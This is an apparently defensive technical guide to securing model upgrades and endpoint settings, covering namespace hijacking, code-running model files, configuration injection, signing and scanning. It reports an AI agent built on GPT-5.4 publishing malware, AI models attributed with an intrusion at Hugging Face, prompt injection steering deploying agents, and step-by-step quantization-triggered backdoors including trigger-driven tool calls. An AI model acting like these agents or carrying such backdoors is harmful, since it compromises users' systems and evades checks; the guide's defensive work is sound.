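# Securing model upgrades and endpoint configuration changes against attack

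## What changes when a model or its endpoint is changed

A machine-learning model in service is a set of files that a server loads to answer requests. Companies replace those files when a newer version answers better, costs less or fixes a flaw. They also change the settings around the model, such as who may call it, which filters screen its answers and where requests go. Securing such a change means making sure that the model and settings in service are the ones the company chose and tested, and that nobody uses the change to steal credentials or take over machines. Most of this is ordinary software security, and the danger often comes from the upgrade process rather than the model. For example, LiteLLM, which makes software that passes applications' requests on to models, reported that its release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version of that software on 21 October 2026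 (LiteLLM, 2026).

### From source code to a running model

Software firms traditionally separated developers, who wanted frequent updates, from operators, who wanted stable systems. DevOps combined the two roles and automated much of the work of moving software from development into operation. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Patrick Debois at the Agile Conference of 2008. The automation is called a CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery), a set of jobs that test, build and publish software whenever somebody changes it. DevSecOps adds security checks to this pipeline. NIST, the US standards agency, took public comments on its *DevSecOps Practices* (2026) until 9 November. The document describes several pipelines that work independently but run in sequence to take a program to production.

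MLOps applies pipeline automation to machine learning. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) explains that a change to the dataset might trigger a nightly training run, much as a change to source code might trigger a nightly build in a conventional pipeline. The pipeline then evaluates the new model and deploys it if it passes. The model can reach customers without human review, so anyone who can alter the data, the evaluation or the passing threshold can alter what runs in production.

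An artifact is any file that a pipeline produces or consumes, such as model weights, a software package, or a container image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run). The pipeline puts finished models into a model registry, the store from which deployments fetch approved versions. People usually request a model by a name or an alias such as "production". This is a mutable reference, because somebody can later point the same name at different content. A digest can't be repointed this way, because it is a cryptographic hash of the file's exact bytes. Requesting an artifact by its digest or commit hash is called pinning. Provenance is a signed record of where an artifact came from and which process built it.

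The inference server fetches the model, loads its weights and answers requests. The endpoint is the server's network address and the settings that apply there. Many companies put a gateway in front, a proxy that sends each application's requests to one or more models and usually holds their API keys. Guardrails are filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs. With Seldon Core, one of the serving platforms that JFrog studied, an engineer, or an attacker with the same permissions, only has to apply a single configuration file to make a model available at once.

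### Five parts, which can change separately

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can read them the way a reviewer reads code. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that a manipulated model may behave normally until selected inputs or conditions trigger hidden behavior, known as a backdoor.

Model weights come with other files, including configuration, the tokenizer that splits text into units, the chat template that assembles instructions and messages into the text the model receives, and sometimes program code. JFrog found in 2024 that most model formats then in use could run code as soon as a user loaded the file. An attack can also work without running any code on the host. On 31 July 2026, MITRE added an entry for tampering with the logic that builds prompts. Formats such as GGUF can store this logic in the same file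 as the weights, and an attacker who edits it can add hidden instructions or redirect the model's use of tools without changing the weights.

Attackers can target the serving software as well as the model. Google's *Risks*, the list of threats in its Secure AI Framework, cites flaws that let attackers remotely run code on TorchServe, a widely used server for PyTorch models. It also cites research on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where models shared infrastructure for inference and a malicious model could tamper with any other. A new model may well need a newer version of the server, so both would change at once.

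The endpoint's settings can also change, including its access rules, guardrails, logging, rate limits and system prompt. Each client application has its own settings too, which specify the address, key and model name it uses. A digest of the weights doesn't detect changes to any of these settings. Someone who changes the address in an application's settings receives every prompt the application sends, even though the model itself is unchanged.

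### Who can make a harmful change

The outside publisher of a model, or of a package used with it, may be malicious or may have lost control of an account. MITRE records a pattern called the "rug pull", in which an attacker publishes a legitimate package, waits until enough people use it and then releases a malicious version, which users install when they upgrade. Hashes and signatures are weak protection here because they confirm only that a file matches its source and miss anything done to it before publication. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies from eight countries issued jointly, makes this point about datasets, and it also applies to weights.

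An attacker with stolen credentials can compromise a model endpoint with limited permissions. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes attacks that IBM's security testers have carried out for clients, starting from credentials of the kind found in file shares, internal wikis, public code repositories and notebooks. In one case, on Amazon's SageMaker platform, the tester needed read and write access to the storage service but only read access to SageMaker itself, and did not need the right to register or approve a model. The tester could download a registered model, add a malicious command to one of its files and put it back in the same place. When the company next deployed the model, the file would open a command shell on the endpoint. JFrog reported in 2024 that anyone with network access could run code on Seldon Core, MLRun or Metaflow in their default configurations, without stolen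 credentials.

Google groups insiders with outsiders who have taken over a privileged insider's account. This makes sense for a defender, since the same account name appears in the logs in both cases. Stronger passwords do not help against a dishonest employee, who already has the permissions, but requiring a second person's approval might.

The provider of a hosted model can change the model's behaviour without the customer deploying anything, and the customer has no model file to hash to check for changes. Such changes can cause problems even without malicious intent. LiteLLM traced one costly fault in July 2026 partly to a poorly documented change in how new Claude models and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used system messages.

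The newest member of the list is an AI agent that can itself edit settings or start a release. Google calls the unintended things such agents do "rogue actions". They can result from planning mistakes or from prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. If an agent can deploy and also reads release notes written by strangers, those strangers may be able to use it to change the production system. Governments have begun to address the wider problem. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a guide to adopting agents, published on 1 May by cybersecurity authorities from five countries.

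### Accidents that look like attacks

Many harmful changes happen without an attacker. Between 4 and 10 July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM's gateway rearranged some messages sent to Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service, which broke prompt caching, the reuse of text that the provider has already processed. According to LiteLLM, the share of requests served from cache fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45% for the customers who reported the fault, and their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers remained correct and no request failed. An attack intended to run up a victim's bill, which MITRE lists as "cost harvesting", could have had much the same financial effect.

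Two other faults from that year resemble a data leak and a denial of service. In March, LiteLLM found that when a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request, the gateway could write API keys in plain text to logs and traces, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them. In February, customers whose access rules covered "all Anthropic models" could not use newly added ones for about three hours because a reload had updated one list of models but not another.

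Monitoring has to catch these effects whether they come from an accident or an attack, but the two call for different responses and different prevention. Returning to the previous version ends an accidental regression but not an attack, because stolen keys still work and the intruder may have altered the previous version too. Signatures don't prevent honest mistakes, because the publisher signs the faulty version too, and tests that are good at finding such mistakes can miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. Since the cause is often unclear at first, it is prudent to preserve the logs and treat a change as a possible attack until someone has explained it.

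### Why the change itself is the dangerous moment

During an upgrade, an attacker may not have to break in, because the company itself takes in new files and runs them on a server that can reach its storage, its network and its customers' messages. The company also gives people and pipelines write access where they normally have only read access, and this temporary access often remains after the upgrade. The February fault at LiteLLM suggests how permissions grow under pressure. The error message was that the key was not allowed to use the new model, and an operator with a queue of failing requests could easily have responded by allowing the key to use everything.

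Deadlines weaken checks. LiteLLM merged a fix for a memory fault on 3 September 2026, but two days later it marked version 1.100.0 as stable without that fix. A ticket filed three days before the release had identified a growth problem in the same code. After the release, one customer had dozens of crashes and thousands of failed requests. No attacker was involved, but a team that can overlook a fault it has already fixed can also overlook a malicious edit.

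The same incident shows why old test results stop applying after a change. The cause was a small function that masks credentials. It had worked correctly on its original inputs, but when a developer applied it to a new kind of record, memory use roughly doubled with every retry. Tests of a model likewise cover only one combination of weights, template, server and guardrails, so changing any of these leaves the company running a combination that nobody has tested.

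Staying on the old version is not safe either, because users who don't install a patch remain exposed to the vulnerability it fixes. JFrog's research led to the publication of more than 20 vulnerabilities in machine-learning platforms.

### The running example: a support assistant moves to version 2

Suppose that a company runs a customer-support assistant on its own servers. The model is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It answers questions and looks up orders, and the company wants to replace version 1 with version 2. These are the parts and the credentials they hold:

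- The CI/CD pipeline has a token for the public site that hosts the model, a credential for writing to the registry and the means to sign what it builds.
- The model registry lists both versions, but the files themselves sit in cloud storage with access keys of its own.
- The inference server can read that storage.
- The gateway holds the API key of a hosted model, to which it sends requests when the company's own server is busy. An administrator's password protects its settings.
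- The support application has a key for the gateway and another for the order database.
- Two engineers can approve a release, and an AI agent can propose one.

This kind of inventory comes before any other protection. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* includes questions about whether a company has a complete list of its models, datasets and related code, and whether anyone could tamper with them unnoticed during development or deployment. The table lists the steps of an upgrade from download to rollback. The last step uses a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version before sending the rest.

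| Step | What an attacker could alter | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain version 2 | Weights, template or code in the download; the content behind a version name | Pinning; a scan of every file; a first load on an isolated machine |
| Test it against version 1 | Test data or pass mark; behaviour that appears only on a trigger | Tests that the pipeline cannot edit; the same normal and hostile inputs for both versions |
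| Build the package | Dependencies, build scripts, the pipeline's secrets | Pinned dependencies; short-lived credentials; provenance |
| Approve and publish | The approval rule; the file behind an approved name | A second person's approval, tied to a digest |
| Load it onto the server | The stored file; the serving software | Verification of digest and signature just before loading |
| Change the endpoint's settings | Access rules, guardrails, logging, standing instructions | Review of each change; comparison of live settings with approved ones |
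| Point the application at it | Address, model name or key | A list of permitted addresses; proof of the server's identity |
| Move traffic, or roll back | Traffic shares, alerts, the saved copy of version 1 | A canary release with alerts on cost, errors and tool use; a digest check on version 1 |

No row in the table can replace another. The file swap that Hawkins describes can happen after testing and approval, so only a check at loading time would stop it. A backdoor planted by the model's developer would pass every digest check in the table, so the company would have to rely on its tests.

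### How the main frameworks sort these threats

Google sorts risks partly by who can reduce them. It assigns Model Source Tampering, which covers a model's code, dependencies and weights, to those who create models. It assigns Model Deployment Tampering, which covers the deployment workflow and the serving software, to both creators and users, and rogue actions and flaws in connected software to users. The first assignment seems too narrow for the running example. The support company can pin, scan and test what it downloads, even though it did not create version 2 and cannot secure the developer's offices.

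Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE built ATLAS because conventional security models, though still essential, do not fully capture the attack paths that AI adds. ATLAS sorts techniques by the attacker's aim, such as gaining access or stealing credentials, and labels how well established each one is. A technique is "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident and "demonstrated" if someone has shown it working against a realistic system. MITRE labels malware inside model files and the abuse of valid accounts as realized, and poisoned weights, altered prompt-building logic and overwritten images in a container registry as demonstrated. A company with little time should therefore begin with files that run code and with stolen credentials, though the labels may partly reflect how hard a poisoned model is to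 notice.

Zhang and colleagues group threats by phase of work and apply STRIDE, an established checklist of threats (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). They also divide security duties among eight roles, from the business stakeholder to a dedicated security engineer. Their planning phase covers whether pretrained models can be trusted, and their deployment phase deals mainly with hostile inputs to a model already in place. This suits a team training its own model, as in their worked example of a pedestrian detector. But a company that downloads a new model every few months has to decide again at each upgrade whether the model can be trusted, when customers already depend on the system.

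## Obtaining the new model and checking its files

To start the upgrade, an engineer at the support company finds version 2 on Hugging Face, copies the model's name into a script and runs the script. The script may download different files from the ones the engineer intended, and the files may run code on the machine that opens them. Pinning and signatures help the company get the right files but do little to stop those files from running code, so the company also needs to scan them and first load them on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

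### How a name comes to mean different files

Hugging Face identifies a model by the publisher's account name and the model's own name, so version 2 might be ExampleLab/assistant-2. When an organisation deletes its account, anybody can register its account name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, describe how an attacker can do this and upload a malicious model under the old model's name. Every script that still contains the old name then downloads the attacker's files.

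When an account is deleted, downloads visibly fail until an attacker registers its name, but a transferred model can be replaced without any interruption. Suppose a larger firm buys ExampleLab and moves the models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing scripts keep working, even if the firm later deletes the ExampleLab account. If an attacker then registers the ExampleLab name and uploads a model with the same title, the old name leads to the attacker's model.

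Saraf and Balassiano tried the method on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face and put a green check mark beside those it had verified. Some of the verified models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model that opened a remote shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the endpoint's container. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, they gained the endpoint's permissions, which gave them an initial foothold in the customer's cloud environment. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist and blocking their deployment. These scans don't protect companies that download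 models with their own scripts.

An attacker can also publish a malicious repository under a name that looks legitimate. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release with a nearly identical description page. A script in the repository fetched malware that steals credentials from Windows machines. The repository reached the site's trending list and more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, so popularity is poor evidence of who published a model.

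A script might also load a stranger's model without any imitation, because loading functions often accept either a local folder or a Hugging Face name in the same argument. Checkmarx found that nobody had registered the account name "checkpoints", a common name for the folder where developers save their models. If that folder were missing, a script might fetch a model from the account instead of stopping. Checkmarx registered the name to keep attackers from using it.

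The company's own systems use changeable names too:

| What a script requests | How it can come to mean something else | What to request instead |
|---|---|---|
| A repository name, such as ExampleLab/assistant-2 | A stranger registers the abandoned account name | The full commit hash, or the company's own copy |
| A branch, such as "main" | The publisher, or a thief with the publisher's password, adds a new commit | The full commit hash |
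| A container tag, such as "server:2.0" | Anyone who can write to the image store uploads another image under that tag | The image's digest |
| A registry alias, such as "production" | Someone moves the alias, or swaps the stored file behind it | A version number and the digests of its files |

### Pinning version 2

Models on Hugging Face are Git repositories, and Git computes a commit hash for every saved state from its contents. For large files such as weights, the commit contains the file's SHA-256 digest instead of the file itself, so the commit hash covers large files too. Hugging Face's libraries fetch the newest commit on the default branch unless a script requests a particular one. After an engineer has looked at a commit, the support company's script should therefore pass that commit's full hash in the `revision` argument.

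If a stranger then takes over the ExampleLab name, the download fails because the stranger's repository doesn't contain the pinned commit. Whoever maintains the script should know in advance that this failure may be a warning, because the quickest way to get a failing job running again is to delete the pin.

After the download, the company computes the SHA-256 digest of each file and stores the list in its registry. The commit hash controls what Hugging Face sends, while the digests let the company independently check the files it received, even after they have left Git. The digests also matter if somebody breaks into the hosting site. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which a malicious dataset ran code on one of the site's machines and the intruder then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed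 the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had modified public models, but the episode makes a compromised hosting site seem more plausible than it did a year ago.

Pinning blocks fixes as well as malicious changes until someone moves the pin. If the engineer chose a malicious model by mistake, pinning preserves that model. A pin also covers only one repository. If a configuration file refers to code in a second repository, that code can change even though the reference to it stays the same.

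### Signing and verifying a model

A pin shows that the files haven't changed since the engineer chose them, but not who made them. A signature can connect the files to a publisher, even if they passed through several websites on the way. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing library it developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented the common format for model signatures.

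To sign a model, the publisher's software first computes a hash of every file and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The manifest covers the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights, so if an attacker adds one line to a configuration file, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. The software then signs the manifest. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue this way and keeps the manifest and signature in a separate bundle, so signing does not alter the model.

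The publisher can sign with a key from its own certificate system, but then it has to guard that key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this. The signer, which can be a person or a pipeline, logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties that identity to a new key for a few minutes. The signing software uses the key to sign the manifest, then discards it. Sigstore also records each signing in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can edit without leaving evidence. Publishers should watch this log for signatures in their name that they didn't make, according to the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*.

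The support company verifies the model before anything loads it. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the model, the signature, the identity the user expects and the provider that vouches for that identity. It recomputes every hash, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer. IBM gives users of its Granite models a command that already contains the IBM address they should expect. It also tells them to first check that nobody has added, removed or modified files in their copy.

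The expected identity is the easiest part to get wrong. An impostor can sign a malicious model in their own name, and a tool that accepts any valid signature will accept it. The engineer should get ExampleLab's signing identity from the developer's own website, because an impostor who controls the model's page can list any identity there.

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular identity or key signed these exact files. Google slightly overstates this when it describes the result as a way to verify that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". An intruder in the developer's build system can also sign files, as happened with LiteLLM's malicious release in October. Thieves also look for credentials and certificates they can use to sign files. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports research by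 the security company Check Point on criminals who use AI agents to steal them.

A valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor added to the weights before signing, and it doesn't show that the model is the one the company wanted. A signature on last year's version remains valid, so an attacker who controls the download could supply an old model with a known flaw and pass the check. The company therefore needs the pin even when the publisher signs everything.

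HiddenLayer lists NVIDIA's catalogue and Google's Kaggle among the sites adopting the OpenSSF format for signing models. If ExampleLab doesn't sign its models, the company can sign its own copy after checking it. Verifying that signature later would reveal a swap in the company's storage, like the one Hawkins carried out on SageMaker, but not anything ExampleLab or an impostor did before the company signed.

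### Files that contain a program

Python's pickle format is the oldest way for a model file to run code. Pickle saves a Python object as a short program that rebuilds the object when the file is loaded, so an attacker can add malicious instructions to that program. PyTorch, the library researchers use to build most open models, traditionally stored weights in a container file with a pickle inside. Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, describes how loading a malicious saved model in NVIDIA's Merlin Transformers4Rec library could give an attacker full administrator rights on the machine.

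PyTorch changed its default in version 2.6 and now loads only weights and simple types unless the programmer chooses otherwise. Hive Security points out that a program which specifies its own pickle module doesn't get this protection. Old scripts may also switch the protection off, often because a model failed to load with it on. An engineer should search the company's code for both cases before the upgrade.

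Hugging Face's safetensors format goes further by removing pickle from the loading of weights altogether. A safetensors file contains the weights and one block of descriptive text in JSON, and has no place for a program. A company that can get version 2 in safetensors should refuse any other format. But the software that reads the other parts of the model may still run code.

### Custom code and the setting that should stop it

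A new kind of model may need code that Hugging Face's libraries don't yet include. The model's publisher can put Python files in the repository and name them under `auto_map` in `config.json`. The libraries normally won't load such a model until the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The publisher's code then runs with all the permissions of the program that loads the model, before the library reads any weights.

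If version 2 has a new architecture that the installed library doesn't support, the error message will include an instruction to set `trust_remote_code=True`, and an engineer in a hurry may follow it. It is usually better to upgrade to a library release that supports the architecture natively, or wait for one. If the company can't wait, someone has to read the model's Python files and pin the commit that contains them.

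vLLM, a widely used inference server, had a configuration class that fetched and ran the code named under `auto_map` even when the user had set `trust_remote_code` to false, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Debian's *CVE-2025-66448* explains how an attacker could exploit this with two repositories. The victim would load a harmless-looking one, whose configuration pointed to malicious code in the other. Someone who inspected only the first repository would not have found the malicious code.

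The transformers library, which loads most open-weight language models, had a similar flaw. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* found that a single field in `config.json` could make the library run code without warning, even with the protection on. The field was meant to select an internal method of calculation, but an attacker could use it to name a repository they controlled. Pluto Security says the flaw affected releases between 29 August 2025 and 4 March 2026, on machines that also had the add-on package kernels. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Both give 5.3.0 as the fix, so the difference matters little to a company that can upgrade.

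GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, describes another case, involving an image-matching model called LightGlue. When transformers 5.2.0 loaded the model, it read `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded `config.json`, so a stranger's file could set it to true even if the user had set it to false.

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Zaban and Shani found that it checked for custom code while downloading a model but decided later, by different rules, which code to run. When the user had named no custom code, the loading step converted Python's empty value, `None`, to text and looked for a file called `None.py`, which the earlier check had not looked for. An attacker who put that file in a repository could run code and still return a working model, so the user would notice nothing.

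The check also didn't run when a model was loaded from a local folder, because it was part of the download function. Copying a model into internal storage is good practice, and Saraf and Balassiano recommend it, but the flawed versions would load any custom code the copy referred to without checking it.

Zaban and Shani also found a race condition. The library fetched the configuration in one request and the remaining files in another, and without a pinned commit each request fetched the newest version. An attacker who changed the repository between the requests could get past the check. The gap lasted only about 0.3 seconds in their tests, but an attacker could make the change and undo it repeatedly until a download fell within the gap. If 10,000 people a day downloaded a popular model for the first time, spread evenly through the day, about 0.035 of them would be in the gap at any moment,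 so the attacker would catch one after about 29 attempts on average. Pinning a commit closes the gap because both requests then fetch from the same version of the repository.

They reported a related weakness in transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged. After a user has agreed to run a repository's code, some loading functions may fetch a newer version of that code than the one in the commit they started from. The library prints a warning but still runs the code. Unless the user pins the revision, their approval therefore applies to whatever the publisher has most recently uploaded.

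### Configuration that can call any function

Some libraries run code from a configuration file even when the publisher supplies no Python file. Unit 42, Saraf and Balassiano's research team at Palo Alto Networks, found this in three open-source libraries, one each from NVIDIA, Salesforce, and Apple working with a Swiss university. All three used Hydra, a tool for building complex programs from settings. Hydra creates a component from a setting that contains the component's name and the values to pass to it.

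Hydra accepts the name of any Python function, although the libraries' developers apparently expected only the names of their own components. An attacker could therefore use the configuration to name a function that runs text as code, and supply the code as its argument. NVIDIA's NeMo library passed the configuration to Hydra without checking it, and the weakness seems to have existed since at least 2020. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used the NeMo format when Unit 42 published its findings in January 2026.

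Two of the libraries worked only with safetensors. Salesforce's Uni2TS read its settings from `config.json`, while Apple's FlexTok could also read them from the metadata inside the safetensors file. The safetensors format worked as designed, but because of how these libraries handled the settings, a repository containing only safetensors and JSON files could still run an attacker's program.

Hydra's repair is a list of forbidden function names, but an attacker can still reach a forbidden function under an unlisted name, through another module that has imported it. NVIDIA's repair to NeMo instead lists permitted packages. Since a permitted package may also have imported something dangerous, NeMo then looks up what each name refers to, and proceeds only if the result is an expected type of component or comes from an expected module. NVIDIA's design is better because an attacker can find a new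 name for a function much more easily than change what the function is.

Unit 42 had found no attacks of this kind by December 2025. It counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way, so the three it examined closely are unlikely to be the only ones with the problem.

The support company can fix these particular flaws by updating its software. Each has a CVE number, which security tools use to identify a published vulnerability.

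| Software | CVE number | How a model could run code | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | CVE-2025-23304 | The configuration named any Python function | 2.3.2 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-66448 | The configuration named code in another repository | 0.11.1 |
| transformers | CVE-2026-4372 | One configuration field named another repository | 5.3.0 |
| diffusers | CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804, CVE-2026-44513 | The library ran code that its check had missed | 0.38.0 |

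A team has to update the library before it downloads version 2, because loading the new model with the old library, even as a test, exposes the team to the flaws that the update removes.

### What scanners find and miss

A model scanner reads files without loading them. For a pickle, it lists the functions that the embedded program would call and flags any that look dangerous. This works well against careless attackers, but attackers can also exploit differences between the scanner and the library that loads the file. For example, malware analysts at ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that attackers had compressed with 7z instead of ZIP, the format PyTorch normally uses. Picklescan, the tool that Hugging Face runs on uploads, did not detect them.

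Scanners can also give different results for the same file. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes a malicious pickle that collected a user's environment variables, where programs often keep API keys, and sent them to a server. Protect AI's scanner, ModelScan, detected the dangerous instruction, but Hugging Face's scan showed no warning. Protect AI chose an example that favours its product, so the case doesn't show which scanner is better overall, but it is still a reason to run a second one, since a scan takes little effort.

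Pickle scanners do not check configuration files, so those files need separate rules. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT EXDIR 101* describes a rule that searches the metadata of NeMo and safetensors models for Hydra settings that contain suspicious code. Someone has to discover the attack technique before anyone can write such a rule. At the time of Unit 42's report, Hugging Face did not mark either format as potentially unsafe or give users an easy way to read the metadata.

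These cases are individual misses and don't show how often scanners fail. Even a good detection rate on known malware would be only partly reassuring, because attackers can run the public scanners themselves and change a file until they no longer flag it. The company should reject a model that a scanner flags, unless someone can explain the alarm, and should treat a clean result as only weak evidence that the model is safe.

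### The AI agent that published malicious models

On 24 November 2026 JFrog described a campaign in which an AI agent built, uploaded and tested malicious models on Hugging Face. The agent belonged to ARTEX, a system that uses language models to carry out attacks, and ran on GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's analysis. Nobody has identified who directed the agent.

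The first model was named llama-3.2-1b-tuned, but its files were malware rather than working weights. The agent had put the same program in two pickle files and in Python files that an `auto_map` entry pointed to. The chat template also tried to break out of Jinja, the language it was written in. Current safeguards would have stopped much of this. PyTorch 2.6 blocks the pickles by default, and transformers blocks the Jinja attack by running templates in a restricted mode, although some inference servers don't. The Python files would run only if a user turned on `trust_remote_code`.

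Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test. As designed, it published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and list of tasks. JFrog could therefore see that the agent was also running a phishing server.

Five hours later the account, under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance. This model had no weights, so a pickle scanner had no file to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The missing weights didn't hinder the attack, because custom code runs before the library looks for weights, though they may look like a mistake by the publisher. The malware searched for storage folders and database settings that suggest a particular model-serving platform, so the operator may have had a specific target.

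Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of any victim. The campaign still shows what such malware looks for. The malware read the environment variables of the container's first process, which often include every secret that the operator gave the container. It also took the token that gives a program access to Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their containers. On the support company's build machine, such malware might also steal the credential for writing to the model registry.

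The malware then sent what it had found to a repository on Hugging Face, using a key the attacker had included in the program. Many companies let their model servers connect to Hugging Face, where they get their models, and few other sites. That restriction wouldn't have stopped this theft. ThreatRoundup recommends a proxy that permits downloads from Hugging Face but blocks uploads. Cutting off the network while the model loads is simpler and blocks more.

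### A procedure for version 2

The support company can combine these protections in the following order.

1. Pin. An engineer finds ExampleLab's account name on the developer's own website, reviews the repository and records the full commit hash. The engineer also updates the loading software, and pins those packages and the container image. The download script requests that commit and nothing else.

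2. Verify. A machine with network access but no company credentials downloads the files, without loading them. It computes their digests and checks the signature against the identity that ExampleLab publishes. This has to happen before anyone deletes or converts a file, because the manifest describes the original set. If there is no signature, the engineer looks for digests that ExampleLab has published somewhere other than the model's page.

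3. Scan. The company runs two scanners over every file, including the small ones. Someone also reads the configuration, looking for `auto_map` entries, references to other repositories and settings that name a Python function. The company then keeps the safetensors files, configuration, tokenizer and chat template, and discards pickles and any scripts that the model doesn't need. If the repository has no weights, the engineer rejects it.

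4. Load in isolation. The engineer copies the remaining files to a temporary machine that has no secrets and no outbound network, and loads them there with `trust_remote_code` off. On a rented cloud machine, the company must also block the internal address from which programs can obtain the machine's own cloud credentials.

The isolated machine acts as a barrier and also lets the company test the model. Loading a language model from local files does not require it to contact the internet, start a command shell or read another process's environment, so monitoring should record any attempt to do so, and the company should reject the model if one occurs. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig credits monitoring for unusual behaviour inside the infrastructure with the discovery of July's intrusion at Hugging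 Face. In the same article, Jeremy Powell, the security chief of Sumo Logic, recommends defences he calls "unglamorous", such as limits on outgoing traffic, separated networks and careful handling of credentials.

Even if the files load without incident the first time, they may not be harmless. Malware can wait for a certain date, or stay inactive until it finds the environment it was written for. The second November model, for example, might have done nothing on a machine without the folders it looked for. The production server should therefore also hold few secrets and have restricted network access. If version 2 loads without incident, the company copies the files to its own storage, signs the new list of digests and destroys the temporary machine. Later steps of the upgrade use that copy instead of downloading from Hugging Face again.

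## Testing the new model before it replaces the old one

The support company now has a signed copy of version 2, and the files have loaded without running anything suspicious. But digests, signatures and malware scanners don't show how the model will answer customers. Someone may have trained it to misbehave under conditions that ordinary tests don't create. Even without an attacker, version 2 may be easier to manipulate than version 1, or may work badly with prompts and guardrails written for version 1.

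### Backdoors that compression activates

Developers usually publish a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Companies that run the model themselves often quantize it, which means rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. The simplest methods split the weights into blocks, divide each weight by the largest one in its block, and round the result to the nearest value in a short list, which has at most 16 entries for 4-bit weights.

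Many different weights round to the same entry. If the list contains 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so an attacker can move a weight within that range without changing the compressed model at all. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, used this freedom to build models that behave well until somebody compresses them. The attack has three steps:

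1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code, in a way that survives compression.
2. For each weight, the attacker calculates the range of values that round to the same entry. The largest weight in each block has to stay fixed, because the rounding of the others depends on it.
3. The attacker trains the uncompressed model to behave well again. Whenever training pushes a weight out of its range, the attacker's program moves it back to the edge.

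The attacker then publishes the uncompressed model. Anyone who compresses it with a method the attacker targeted gets exactly the malicious model from step 1. In one test, before compression, 82.6% of the code that the attacked StarCoder-3b wrote was free of the vulnerabilities the researchers checked for, compared with 70.5% for the original model. A team comparing the uncompressed models would therefore have had a reason to prefer the malicious one. After 8-bit compression, the attacked model's figure was 2.8%.

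GGUF is a popular file format for compressed models. Its most common compression methods adjust the scale of each block to reduce rounding error, so an attacker can't calculate the exact range in which each weight can change and still round to the same entry. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that approximate ranges are enough for an attack. They let each weight move only between its original value and its rounded value, and most weights still rounded to the same entry. With somewhat wider ranges, they could use one model to target nine GGUF settings at once.

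Switching to a different compression method gives little protection. The GGUF attack largely failed to insert advertising when tried on two other methods, HQQ and GPTQ. But *Widening the Gap* reports high success rates against GPTQ, AWQ and further GGUF methods. The attack in that paper puts very large weights into selected blocks, which makes other weights in those blocks round to zero.

The support assistant can look up orders, so a backdoor could affect its actions as well as its words. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) built models that call a tool of the attacker's choice only when the model is compressed and its input contains a trigger phrase. They served the same file at two endpoints that differed only in the compression setting, so a digest check on the weights would have passed at both. The uncompressed endpoint behaved normally, while the 4-bit endpoint made the malicious call on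 every triggered attempt.

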